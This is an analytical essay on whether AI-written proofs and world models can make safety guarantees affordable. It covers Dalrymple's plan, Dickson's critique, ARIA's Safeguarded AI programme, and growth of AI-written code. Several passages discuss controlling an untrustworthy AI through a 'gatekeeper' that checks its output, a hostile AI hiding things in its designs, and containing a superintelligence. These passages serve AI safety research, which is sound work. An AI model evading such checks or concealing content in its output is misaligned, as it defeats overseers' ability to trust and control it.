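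A language model can also write a world model as a program or a set of equations, which people can read. It can then revise the program until its predictions match recorded data. But a good match is weak evidence about what happens outside the range of the data. Suppose a spring stretches 1 cm for each newton of force, and the records stop at 10 newtons. A program that applies this rule at every force fits all the records, but it also predicts a stretch of 50 cm at 50 newtons, where the real spring might snap.

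Tests on software suggest that this is a serious problem even when data are plentiful. In the SysMoBench tests, Claude's model of the Etcd database described a textbook algorithm rather than the actual code. An AI modeling a worn pump could make the same mistake by describing a new one. Software is also easier to model, because the code determines what the program does and agents can quickly run tens of thousands of tests on it, as they did for CPython. Tests on a power station take longer, and some would destroy it.

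Scientific theory that is already written down should be easier for AI to formalize, because the task resembles formalizing mathematics. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the first founding paper, cites a group that is formalizing chemical physics in Lean. Such a library would help many later projects, but it would supply only the general laws, and each project would still have to measure its own equipment.

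### Dalrymple's case for simple laws

David Dalrymple, the lead author of the second founding paper, makes the most ambitious argument that people can build adequate world models. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says that the best engineering designs, such as a modern graphics processor, have billions of parts and are too complicated for anyone to understand fully, while the best scientific theories are short. He expects AI to produce designs and accompanying proofs that people can't understand, but thinks the proofs can rest on scientific assumptions that people can just about audit.

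Dalrymple also thinks the known laws of physics are right at the scale of human infrastructure, because physicists have tested them at energies and distances far beyond any that affect a power grid. When the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, objects that a world model only moves the uncertainty somewhere else, Dalrymple replies that a model is "not a simulator". He says it should let someone prove, for instance, that the chance of three simultaneous hurricanes is below 1 per cent, but it will not forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

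For large systems, he relies on assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for each part assumes what the proofs for the other parts guarantee. Two adjoining rooms show how this works. Each has its own thermostat, and each room's gap also affects the other. If x and y are the gaps and v is any outside disturbance, then for the first room:

*next x = 0.5x + 0.25y + v*

Suppose v is at most 0.05 in either direction. If y is at most 0.2, the other room contributes at most 0.05, so the total disturbance is at most 0.1 and x stays within 0.2 as before. The proof for the second room is the same with x and y exchanged. The two proofs can rely on each other without being circular because each uses only the other room's gap a minute earlier. If both gaps start within 0.2, they stay there. If the rooms affect each other only weakly, a building with a thousand rooms would need a thousand short proofs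 instead of one enormous one.

That proviso matters because if each room passed on half of its gap instead of a quarter, even a tiny steady draught could make both gaps grow without limit. Power grids can fail in a similar way, when one failure overloads neighbouring lines. Assume-guarantee reasoning saves more modelling work when engineers have already isolated a system's parts from each other.

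Dalrymple would also let neural networks take part in the proofs. Solving an equation for the flow of a fluid can be very hard, but if a network proposes a solution, a checker can measure how closely it satisfies the equation. AI provers are useful for the same reason, since checking a proof is easier than finding one. However, a solution that nearly satisfies the equation is guaranteed to be close to the true solution only if errors don't grow. If they double every day, an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten days.

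He imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing the scientific model's assumptions with help from AI. If 100,000 scientists each spent a year on the audit at $100,000 apiece, it would cost $10 billion. That would be a reasonable price for a model that every power company and drug factory could share, but far too much for any single project. The cost per guarantee therefore depends on how many people use the model.

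In mid-2026, Dalrymple described the work his former programme had funded as mostly theory, with nothing yet for outsiders to try. He expected a thesis of several hundred pages in September and useful tools by the end of 2027, though he no longer thinks this timeline is early enough for his original plan. He named supply chains, aerospace, drug manufacturing and power grids as targets. These are sensible choices because engineers already have equations for much of what happens in them.

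He estimates that tasks with fully specifiable, unique answers generate 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Even 5 per cent would be more than $5 trillion a year in a world economy of a little over $100 trillion. His example is the design of a protective mask. The specification would set limits on cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps 50 tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one design qualifies. A hostile AI could then refuse to answer, but it could not hide anything in the design.

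Dalrymple gives this as a personal estimate without explaining how he reached it, so it is only a rough guide. It also depends on an unusually strict condition. A buyer who trusts the designer a little more might accept any mask that meets the safety limits, and far more tasks would then qualify. However, the estimate covers what would be possible in principle, given enough time to write the specifications. The share of tasks for which somebody could afford to write them soon must be smaller.

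### Dickson's critique and the replies

The most detailed case against guarantees about the physical world is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024). Andrew Dickson agrees that AI is likely to help with proofs, but expects the difficulty of modelling the physical world to prevent such guarantees. His first example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that its software would not fail because of its own bugs. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions, which have failed about half the time. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

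Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a complete simulation of both. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting conditions. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need a million times as much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

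Human behaviour is even harder to model. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone would require modelling every person who might read it and deciding whether a genuine photograph shown out of context counts as misinformation.

Many of the replies under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accuse Dickson of attacking a stronger claim than his opponents make. A commenter named Agustin points out that guaranteed safe AI requires a limit on the probability of harm, not a failure rate of zero. This is correct about Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows any range. Dickson answers that Tegmark and Omohundro did write as if proofs would make harm impossible, which is also correct. But a probabilistic guarantee still requires data. In the reservoir example, somebody has to know whether the chance of a rise is 1/3 or 0.4.

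Omohundro's best reply is that a proof doesn't need a simulation. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring conserves its total energy E, so if the spring's stiffness is k, the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point. With one joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that distance is 10 cm, and the limit always holds, without tracking the motion. This undermines Dickson's assumption that guarantees require precise simulation. But the method requires finding a conserved or decreasing quantity, and another commenter doubts that one exists for a brain or a large neural network. Omohundro agrees that such systems are hard to predict and proposes restricting what they can do instead of predicting it.

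Other commenters debated whether knowing the laws of physics is enough, using the freezing of water as an example. One side argued that an unlimited computer could work out the freezing point from the known laws. The other replied that in practice, scientists always need measurements to decide which approximations to use. Both can be right, but the second point affects how much work safety guarantees would take. Dalrymple concedes that not all scientific models are yet in a form that computers can use.

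Omohundro also cites bridges, which engineers design by explicit rules and which often last for generations. An AI could therefore design a bridge and prove that it obeys the rules. A commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still fails. An AI that searches hard for the cheapest permitted design might find the same gaps without hostile intent. Omohundro accepts that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and wants new rules that would. Those rules would be a new world model, which someone would have to fund.

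One commenter pointed to ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Researchers applied formal verification to it in 2015, and US aviation authorities have since adopted it. Another commenter noted that the proofs covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The example shows that people can prove useful things about moving machines, but it also supports Dickson's prediction that such guarantees will concern simplified models.

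Even when a model is correct, a guarantee based on it holds only if the actual machine matches the model. Dickson observes that a buyer can't easily tell whether a machine has the circuits described in the proof and no hidden changes. He expects guarantees about physical systems to require continuous inspection. AI provers don't reduce that cost, which recurs for every machine, but tamper-detecting hardware of the kind Omohundro proposes might.

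Since 2024, AI has become much better at proof search, as Dickson partly expected. He also argued that human-level AI would not transform modelling, because experts had already spent millions of hours on it. That argument looks weaker now that agents can do years of formal work in days. It still holds where models lack measurements, since more agents can't speed up the collection of a three-year record of disturbances.

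For DNA synthesis, Omohundro avoids modeling biology. A synthesiser could reject any sequence without a digital signature from an approved body, and a proof would show that nobody can bypass the check. This would stop a buyer from ordering smallpox. But the approved body would still have to judge which new sequences are safe, and the proof would not help if that body signed a dangerous one.

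## Surveys, forecasts and changes of plan

Researchers can test the first three claims of the bet today, on theorems, programs and simulated machines. The fourth, that affordable guarantees will arrive before entrenchment, is about the future, so the evidence so far is what informed people expect and how they spend money based on those expectations. Most of these forecasts concern software components and whole systems. The largest funding programme set out to guarantee AI's effects on the world but has since turned mainly to software.

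### What expert ratings can show

In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey that asked formal-methods experts about importance and tractability for AI safety. Such ratings help a funder choose between projects, but they poorly predict when a problem will be solved, because one that everyone calls tractable might take two years or twenty years to solve.

Surveys can also rest on very few opinions. *Expert Survey* (2025) surveyed 53 experts on 105 areas of AI safety research. It scored each area's promise by multiplying its average ratings for importance and tractability, both out of 5. Monitoring of AI agents scored 4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7 out of 25, apparently from nine people's ratings. Evaluations of AI's hacking abilities scored 19.1 from four people's ratings. If one of those four had rated importance 3 instead of 5, the score would have dropped to 17.

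Six of the ten areas the experts rated most promising were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, and the experts generally preferred practical evaluation and monitoring to theoretical work. This is slight evidence against the bet, but the survey predates nearly all the results that made proof search cheap.

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) used a larger sample, putting 30 questions to 130 specialists, including three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias the respondents share. People who have spent their careers on formal methods probably think the field matters, and in 2020 they had no reason to expect that AI would soon write the proofs.

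### Irving's targets for 2027

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the June survey, forecasts that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips will be verified by 2027, with a caveat about AI-written specifications. As of December 2026, that leaves a few weeks if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or about 13 months if it means by the end of the year.

How close the targets are depends on what counts as verified. CompCert was a verified compiler long before AI could write proofs, so a single verified compiler would not mean much. Most of the world's C code is compiled with GCC or Clang, and nobody has verified either as a whole.

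The Linux kernel has roughly 40 million lines of code. At seL4's rate of 23 lines of proof per line of C, verifying it would take about 920 million lines of proof, five times what Claude wrote in a few weeks for the fuzzing harnesses. That volume is no longer out of reach, though seL4's rate is probably far too low for a program about 4,600 times as long, since longer statements seem to need disproportionately long proofs. The kernel also runs many threads that share memory, and few tests of AI provers have covered concurrent code. A new version comes out every two months or so, and each one would require repairs to the proof. So far, Claude has verified the kernel's code for one compression format.

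In chip design, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* describes how one person with consumer AI subscriptions built and verified a complete stack in five weeks, from an application down to tapeout, the point at which a chip design goes to the factory. The author, a formal-methods specialist, does not claim that other researchers could do the same. A commercial processor would also be much harder to build and verify, because it has billions of transistors and many features that its designers must keep to support old software.

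The Signal proofs are better evidence that Irving's pace is possible, because Signal's code was already in wide use. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that the project took four weeks. The researchers also ran their system on older versions of Signal with known vulnerabilities, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not be verified.

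That second test is relevant to Irving's caveat, because the old versions might have passed if the specification had been too weak to exclude those flaws. Any team whose software has a history of serious bugs could run the same check, and it would catch some of the faulty specifications that auditors have found in AI's work. It can't catch a specification that omits a danger nobody has encountered yet.

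By the end of 2027, somebody will probably have verified useful parts of all three targets. A proof that the whole Linux kernel works correctly looks very unlikely by then, and nobody has yet shown that such a proof could be kept up to date with the kernel's releases.

### What ARIA stopped paying for

Funders' decisions deserve more attention than forecasts, because a funder that acts on a forecast gives up other uses of its money, while forecasters lose little if they are wrong. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and has changed its plan for the programme substantially since 2024.

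Ammann, who now directs the programme, says it originally had two aims. The first was to show that leading AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that demonstration to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's output against a specification before anyone acts on it. ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications.

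The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced in April that nine teams across the UK would work on the applications. One of the programme's teams, which works on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its models. AI provers can't do much to shorten the interviewing.

For machine learning, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the AI abilities that the gatekeeper needed. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) dates the call for the main award to 27 June 2025.

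ARIA cancelled the award in November, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He thought a dedicated team had become much less valuable because he expected many of the abilities it was meant to develop "to come online soon by default". Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected.

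Dalrymple's explanation has held up well for proof search. Within a year, cheap general models in a simple loop were matching systems built specially for proving theorems, so £18 million spent on a specialised prover would probably have bought little that lasted. It is less clear that general models have supplied the other abilities the plan needed. They still write many faulty specifications, and a model of a power grid still needs measurements of the grid. Outsiders also can't tell how good the proposals were, and an agency with disappointing applicants might give the same explanation.

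ARIA then dropped the planned second round of cyber-physical applications, in which software controls machines or industrial processes. According to the web page of Ammann's programme, these applications were supposed to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, while it was still possible that high-risk AI would not become openly available. The page says AI progressed too quickly for that. Existing teams could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

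ARIA said it preferred software partly because projects in information technology get feedback much faster and because AI would change society sooner than expected. Its decision does not show that physical modelling had failed. But it is unwelcome news for anyone hoping for early guarantees about the physical world, because a funder committed to such guarantees, with about two years left to run, concluded that its money would do more good elsewhere.

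The May 2026 thesis made the new plan official. Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA had become more optimistic about what AI could do, which supports the bet's claim about proof search. But the gatekeeper plan also depends on international agreement, and making proofs easier to produce can't solve that problem.

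### Eight projects and their price

ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* asks whether AI-assisted verification is ready for an effort on the scale of Y2K, when programmers in the late 1990s repaired software that stored years as two digits. In the essay, ARIA offered £20 million to teams that would try. It eventually committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

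In one of them, Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland are verifying software that serves large language models to users. Such software often runs several customers' queries on the same graphics processor, so a flaw in the separation between them could expose one customer's data to another. A different kind of flaw could let an attacker shut the service down. Their proofs would cover the software around the AI model but would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless.

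Funded teams work in eight-week sprints and have to state their assumptions about attackers. A separate team then attacks each verified system. The sprints and the attacks both suit a field in which AI provers improve every few months, because a team can raise its ambitions at the next sprint and the attackers may find a gap between the specification and what people need.

The awards average £2.75 million, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for a further round with a cut-off in October 2026. Computing for one of Claude's no-crash proofs may have cost around $9,000, although that figure is a guess. An award, by contrast, pays people to choose a target, write a specification, build a production-grade component, withstand the attacks and find users. ARIA deliberately asks for ambitious projects, but anyone who wants a verified component that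 real organisations will adopt should still budget for much more than the proof.

The people making these decisions have a stake in the answer. Kathleen Fisher ran the HACMS programme, which produced the hard-to-hijack quadcopter. She appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* as a researcher at RAND, a US policy institute, and is now ARIA's chief executive. She has good reason to want HACMS to scale, though few people know better how much work it took. Independent attackers are a good safeguard against wishful thinking, provided that ARIA publishes the failures as readily as the successes.

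### Five years or sixty

Dalrymple wrote the first version of the plan in 2022 under the name open agency architecture. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he recalls estimating that it would take 5 to 10 years, which many people considered absurdly short. He says Connor Leahy, founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, thought it would take 30 to 60 years and called it hopeless. Counting from 2022, the plan would be completed between 2027 and 2032 by Dalrymple's estimate and between 2052 and 2082 by Leahy's.

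Dalrymple gave both figures from memory four years later, and people tend to remember old arguments in their own favour. If he recalls them correctly, neither forecast has failed yet. He considers the engineering on schedule because he expects some useful tools by the end of 2027. But the plan called for a complete method for safely getting useful work out of an untrustworthy AI. Early modelling tools would be a start on that, and finishing it could still take until 2032 or well beyond.

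He now thinks that even his own dates are too late for the original purpose, which was to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. He says the method would already have to be ready to do that.

Besides the timing, Dalrymple objects that the plan assumed everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use the method or an equivalent. He gave up on that assumption after Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had a huge project to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines. He argues that Chinese leaders have reason to think the project might succeed, whether or not it does, so they have little reason to accept a slowdown. If he is right, the tools might have gone unused even if they had been perfect and ready in 2022.

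That conclusion depends more on a reading of Chinese politics than on verification, which is Dalrymple's area of expertise. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Dalrymple, suspected that he was the more hopeful of the two about relations with China. Dalrymple accepts that a frightening accident could change governments' minds, and he thinks a US–Chinese agreement to keep the most capable models from the general public is feasible.

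He has become much less worried about AI, so his "too late" should not be read as despair. According to the programme's introduction, his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has fallen from above 70 per cent in 2022 to below 5 per cent. He expects many AI systems to be trustworthy and wants them to use proofs to cooperate against the ones that are not. He has also left the director's job to work on a different approach to AI safety, so he has less reason to defend the old plan's schedule and some reason to stress its limits. Even so, his admission that his own programme missed its purpose is more credible than a claim of success would have been.

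### Cheap is not the same as cheap in time

Faster AI progress makes verification affordable sooner, but it can also bring forward the date by which the guarantees are needed, so they may still arrive too late.

Suppose AI becomes good enough to make guarantees affordable g years before it becomes dangerous enough that people need them. If AI progress speeds up by a factor s, that interval shrinks to g/s. Some of the work does not speed up with AI, such as collecting measurements, agreeing on requirements and persuading organisations to replace what they have. If this takes L years once AI is good enough, the guarantees are ready in time only if:

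*L < g/s*

With g = 4 and L = 3, the guarantees arrive with a year to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the interval g falls to two years while L stays at 3, so the guarantees arrive a year late, even though AI became able to produce them sooner than planned. These numbers are invented, but ARIA's experience was similar. The progress that made its machine-learning strand unnecessary also left too little time for the rest of the plan.

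The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* was published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027". Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Ammann's programme ends at the end of 2027, when Dalrymple's first tools are also due. If the group is right, there is a roughly even chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before those tools exist.

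| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple in 2022, as he recalls it | A complete method for using untrusted AI safely | 2027–2032 |
| Leahy, as Dalrymple recalls it | The same | 2052–2082 |
| Irving | Verified compilers, Linux kernel and major chips | By 2027 |
| Dalrymple in 2026 | Some useful tools for modelling | End of 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

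The group's forecast changed a lot in one update. Previously, even the member who expected such an AI soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory, and a forecast that depends so much on one estimate could move back again. The authors are best known for a scenario with 2027 in its name, so they may also find it easier than others would to return to that year. But they had published later dates when they thought the evidence supported them, which makes it harder to dismiss the new dates as stubbornness.

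Recent errors in forecasting AI proof search have mostly been underestimates. Fortnow and the engineers at Runtime Verification both revised cautious views of what AI could do, and Dalrymple underestimated a whole year of new models. Kleppmann's prediction of fully automatic proving within a few years may also be too cautious. It therefore seems sensible to expect cheap proofs somewhat earlier than specialists predict.

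There is no such record for specifications and world models. Forecasts about them are few and mostly unresolved, and the work depends more on people and measurements, so it would be a mistake to bring those dates forward by the same amount.

How much a delay matters depends on what the guarantee is for. A proof meant to keep a superintelligence contained is useless once an uncontained one exists. A verified firewall, which Dalrymple suggested in 2025 as a first demonstration for ARIA's tools, would protect a power station from the day someone installed it, even if AI had made attacks easy years earlier. The new plan can succeed one component at a time, without the near-universal adoption by a deadline that the original plan needed. This better suits what AI provers can already do, but its goal is much more modest.

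Forecasts of superhuman AI don't predict when unverified software will become entrenched, either. A hospital can become dependent on such software long before any AI outperforms the best researchers. An AI that does outperform them might make that software cheap to replace, so that a dependence that looked permanent in 2026 would be easy to undo in 2030. The hospital would still have to stay open during the replacement.

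## Observation of deployment: is verification keeping up?

People can already measure how much code AI writes and how much of the software in use has proofs, though nobody can yet settle whether affordable guarantees will arrive before entrenchment. Companies publish figures for AI-written code, but nobody publishes a total for verified code, so the evidence on verification consists of examples. Most of these concern software components, a few concern whole systems, and almost none concern the effects of AI systems on the world.

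### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 2.1 years apart, so daily code per engineer grew roughly sixfold a year.

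Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic. As Montoro points out, Anthropic also doesn't define a "contribution". It doesn't state how much of the code reaches users without human changes, either. Volume is a poor measure of useful software, as it was for the Riemann proof.

AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent by April 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. If Google's programmers still write as much code themselves as they did in 2024, the total has tripled in 18 months, because their share has fallen from 75 per cent to 25 per cent. That is about a doubling every year. If they now write less because they spend their time directing AI, the total has grown more slowly.

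The broadest data come from GitHub, where most open-source projects and many companies keep their code. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion commits (saved sets of changes) a month in October 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Merged pull requests, which are proposed changes a project has accepted, rose fourfold. GitHub added 4 million processor cores during the year to handle the load.

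AI agents wrote the first draft of 17 per cent of GitHub pull requests in March and more than 40 per cent in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They drafted 110 million requests in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the number of other requests also grew, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, so agents have added to the work that people start and have not simply replaced it.

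GitHub's totals are less reliable than its growth rates. A sixfold rise to 7.4 billion commits a month implies about 1.2 billion a month in autumn 2025, but GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) counted nearly 1 billion for that whole year. The company must have changed what it counts. In April 2026, its chief operating officer was still comparing 275 million commits a week with 1 billion in all of 2025, in a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026).

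| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | about 6 times |
| Commits on GitHub | 6 times |
| Merged pull requests on GitHub | 4 times |
| New code at Google, if people write as much as before | about 2 times |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. An agent may commit its work every few minutes where a person would do so once a day, which raises the number of commits without producing more software. Merged pull requests are probably a better measure, since a person or an automated system had to accept each one.

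### How much deployed software has proofs

By length, verified software is a tiny share of all software. The verified code in the HACL* cryptographic library and the seL4 kernel together amounts to less than 0.4 per cent of the length of the Linux kernel. Lean appeared in a little over 8,000 GitHub repositories in early 2026, while GitHub hosted 630 million projects in 2025, or about one Lean repository for every 79,000 projects. This ratio is a rough indicator of verified software's share and could be wrong by a wide margin in either direction, because many of the Lean repositories contain mathematics, other proof assistants have repositories too, and much of GitHub consists of abandoned experiments.

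The share is much larger when measured by use. Firefox and Linux both include code from HACL*, so a large part of the world's internet users rely on it. Microsoft uses verified code to read incoming network messages in Hyper-V, the software that lets several customers share one machine in its cloud. Amazon Web Services uses verified authorisation software to decide whether to allow each request to its cloud, about a billion times a second.

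The difference arises because companies tend to verify small pieces of code that handle a lot of activity. If a service has a million lines of code and every request must pass a 1,000-line access check, verifying the check covers 0.1 per cent of the code and 100 per cent of the requests. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but the other 999,000 lines can still mishandle a request after the check has let it in.

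Blockchain companies also pay for proofs. A typical blockchain program is short, controls other people's money and is hard to change after publication. A bug can therefore quickly lose those people a lot of money, while the proof needs little upkeep. Most software doesn't put so much money at immediate risk, and its proofs would need more upkeep, so demand from blockchain companies is weak evidence that a hospital or a games studio would also pay for proofs.

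AI has recently produced new proofs, but most people who rely on the 123 libraries in Claude's no-crash project still run versions that the project's theorems don't cover.

### A model of the race

A simple model shows which numbers matter. Suppose the amount of new code multiplies by g each year and the amount of newly verified code multiplies by v. If the verified share of new code is f today, after t years it will be:

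*f · (v/g)ᵗ*

Suppose people need proofs for a share c of new code. Setting the formula equal to c and solving for t gives the time until verification catches up:

*t = log(c/f) / log(v/g)*

Suppose the amount of new code doubles each year, while the amount verified starts at 0.1 per cent of that and triples each year. The verified share then grows by half annually, from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.225 per cent, and reaches 100 per cent in about 17 years. If the amount verified grows tenfold each year instead, the share grows fivefold annually and reaches 100 per cent in a little over four years.

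Most software doesn't need a proof. If only a critical 1 per cent does, and all verification effort goes there, the verified share of software has to rise only tenfold. That takes about six years if verification triples each year, or a year and a half if it grows tenfold each year.

New code may be growing faster than this, as the GitHub figures suggest:

| Growth of new code per year | Verification triples: all code | Verification triples: critical 1% | Verification grows tenfold: all code | Verification grows tenfold: critical 1% |
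|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 17 years | 5.7 years | 4.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 4 times | never | never | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | never | never | 13.5 years | 4.5 years |

When the total amount of code grows faster than the amount of verified code, the verified share falls, even if people produce more proofs. If total code grew sixfold and verified code threefold in the first year, the share would drop from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent.

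The table mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the two growth rates. The longer times in it are not forecasts. If the amount of new code written per year doubled annually for seventeen years, it would reach 131,000 times today's level, and it is hard to imagine anyone using that much.

It also assumes that critical code grows as fast as everything else, which is probably too pessimistic. AI makes it easy to produce huge numbers of phone apps, but there is much less need for new operating-system kernels. If critical code grew by only 20 per cent a year while the amount of it that had been verified tripled each year, the verified share would rise from a tenth to all of it in about two and a half years. Much of the dispute about timing therefore depends on whether AI-written code ends up in critical systems or mostly in programs whose failure hurts nobody.

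A survey of the few thousand most widely used software packages would settle some of this. It would record, for every release, whether it has a proof, which properties the proof covers and whether an automated build reran it. Two such surveys a year apart would give both f and v. The current evidence isn't enough to estimate v, which is a yearly rate, because Claude's 239 no-crash proofs arrived in a single burst.

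### Why unverified software is hard to replace

Software becomes entrenched as other programs come to rely on its behaviour, including behaviour its developers never intended, and as staff learn to work around its faults. Replacing it then also requires changing everything that depends on it.

The programming language can be an obstacle too. A proof about a program needs an exact definition of what each instruction in its language means, and many popular languages, such as Python, were developed without one. A company with 20 years of scripts in such a language would need a formal definition built and tested before it could prove anything about them. Compiled programs can avoid this problem if the proof is about their machine code, because processor instructions are defined more clearly. For a script, however, the machine code belongs to the interpreter that runs it, and a proof that the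 interpreter never crashes would not show that the script pays the right person.

Upkeep limits how much verified code an organisation can have. Suppose a team can prove 100,000 lines a year, a fifth of its verified code changes each year, and proving a changed line again takes as much work as the first proof. The verified code then stops growing at 500,000 lines, because re-proving the 100,000 lines that change each year takes all of the team's capacity.

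The record at seL4 suggests that repair can take even more work. Per line of changed code, the harder of the two changes described earlier took more than three times as much work as the original proof. At that rate, the hypothetical team could keep fewer than 150,000 lines verified. The other change was far easier, so the true average is unknown. If AI reduced the work of a repair to a tenth of that of a new proof, the limit would rise to 5 million lines.

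Even a finished, well-maintained and free verified replacement may have few users. seL4 has had its proof since 2009 and has been open source since 2014, yet it runs on a small fraction of the machines that run Linux, which supports far more hardware and software. CompCert has not displaced GCC or Clang, which optimise more aggressively and support more kinds of processor. Users who switch to the verified product lose these features, and the proof doesn't make up for the loss if they need them.

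Amazon's authorisation software avoided this problem. Its engineers spent four years rebuilding the old version in Dafny, checked that the new one made the same decisions, and switched in 2024. The new version was also about three times as fast, which customers could notice. Amazon owned both versions, so it could make the switch itself, whereas the developers of a new compiler would have to persuade millions of users.

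Many buyers can't tell good software from bad. George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. Suppose a verified component costs $20,000 to make and is worth $25,000 to a buyer, while an unverified one costs $10,000 and is worth $12,000. Both suppliers advertise their components as "verified". A buyer who thinks half of these claims are true will pay at most the average value, $18,500. The honest supplier would lose money at that price, so it leaves the market. Buyers can then get only the unverified component, even though they would have paid enough to cover the cost of a verified one if they could identify it.

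The audits of Cryspen's libraries showed that false labels do occur in this market. But unlike a used-car buyer, a software buyer who receives the proof can run the checker to confirm that the proof is valid, though the buyer, or somebody the buyer trusts, still has to read the specification.

Official rules do little to encourage code verification. The top level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, requires a formally verified design but not a machine-checked proof that the code follows it. A company that has already paid for the certification paperwork will hesitate to buy a proof that doesn't earn a higher rating.

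### How AI loosens the hold

AI could weaken several of these obstacles at once. Old languages matter less if programs can be moved out of them cheaply. In Google's best example, reported by The Decoder, AI agents and developers together completed a complex code migration six times faster than they could have a year earlier, though Google gave few details about the project. *lf-lean*, an experiment in translating a textbook, went further by proving that each translated piece matched its original. If the two methods can be combined, an owner could replace an old program with one written in a language with exact rules and have a proof that customers would see no difference.

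Such a proof would remove one of the main reasons to fear a replacement, but some of the work would remain. Suppose translation and testing make up 60 per cent of the cost of replacing a hospital's records system, and the rest goes on training staff, moving data and running the old and new systems side by side. If AI cuts the cost of translation and testing to a sixth, the total falls only by half.

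In principle, AI also reduces the work of repairing proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs about part of the Signal messaging app that a computer reruns after every change to the code. An error appears whenever a change breaks an invariant and might make the program crash. Signal's own engineers maintain and extend these proofs as part of their normal work, which is some of the best available evidence that ordinary developers can work with proofs. However, Cryspen sells verification and gives no figure for the hours involved, and the proofs cover only the core of the new code.

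AI also raises the number of repairs. Suppose a library receives ten changes a month, and each one takes an hour of proof repair. If coding agents raise that to 60 changes, each repair has to take ten minutes to keep the monthly total at ten hours. Verified code therefore becomes easier to maintain only if AI speeds up proof repair by more than it increases the number of changes that need it. Requiring agents to submit each code change with its repaired proof would at least prevent a backlog from forming.

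### Attacks as a source of demand

Companies might buy more proofs if attacks on unverified software became more common or more damaging. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, according to press reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the worldwide rush of emergency updates that followed. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, and Amazon later traced an attempted attack to 17 October, before the flaws were public.

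The fixes were for PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5. One writer whom Tsai quotes had heard that the flaws might go back as far as PHP 5, which was released in 2004. If so, the owner of a site running an older version would have to move to a newer one or find someone to adapt the fix.

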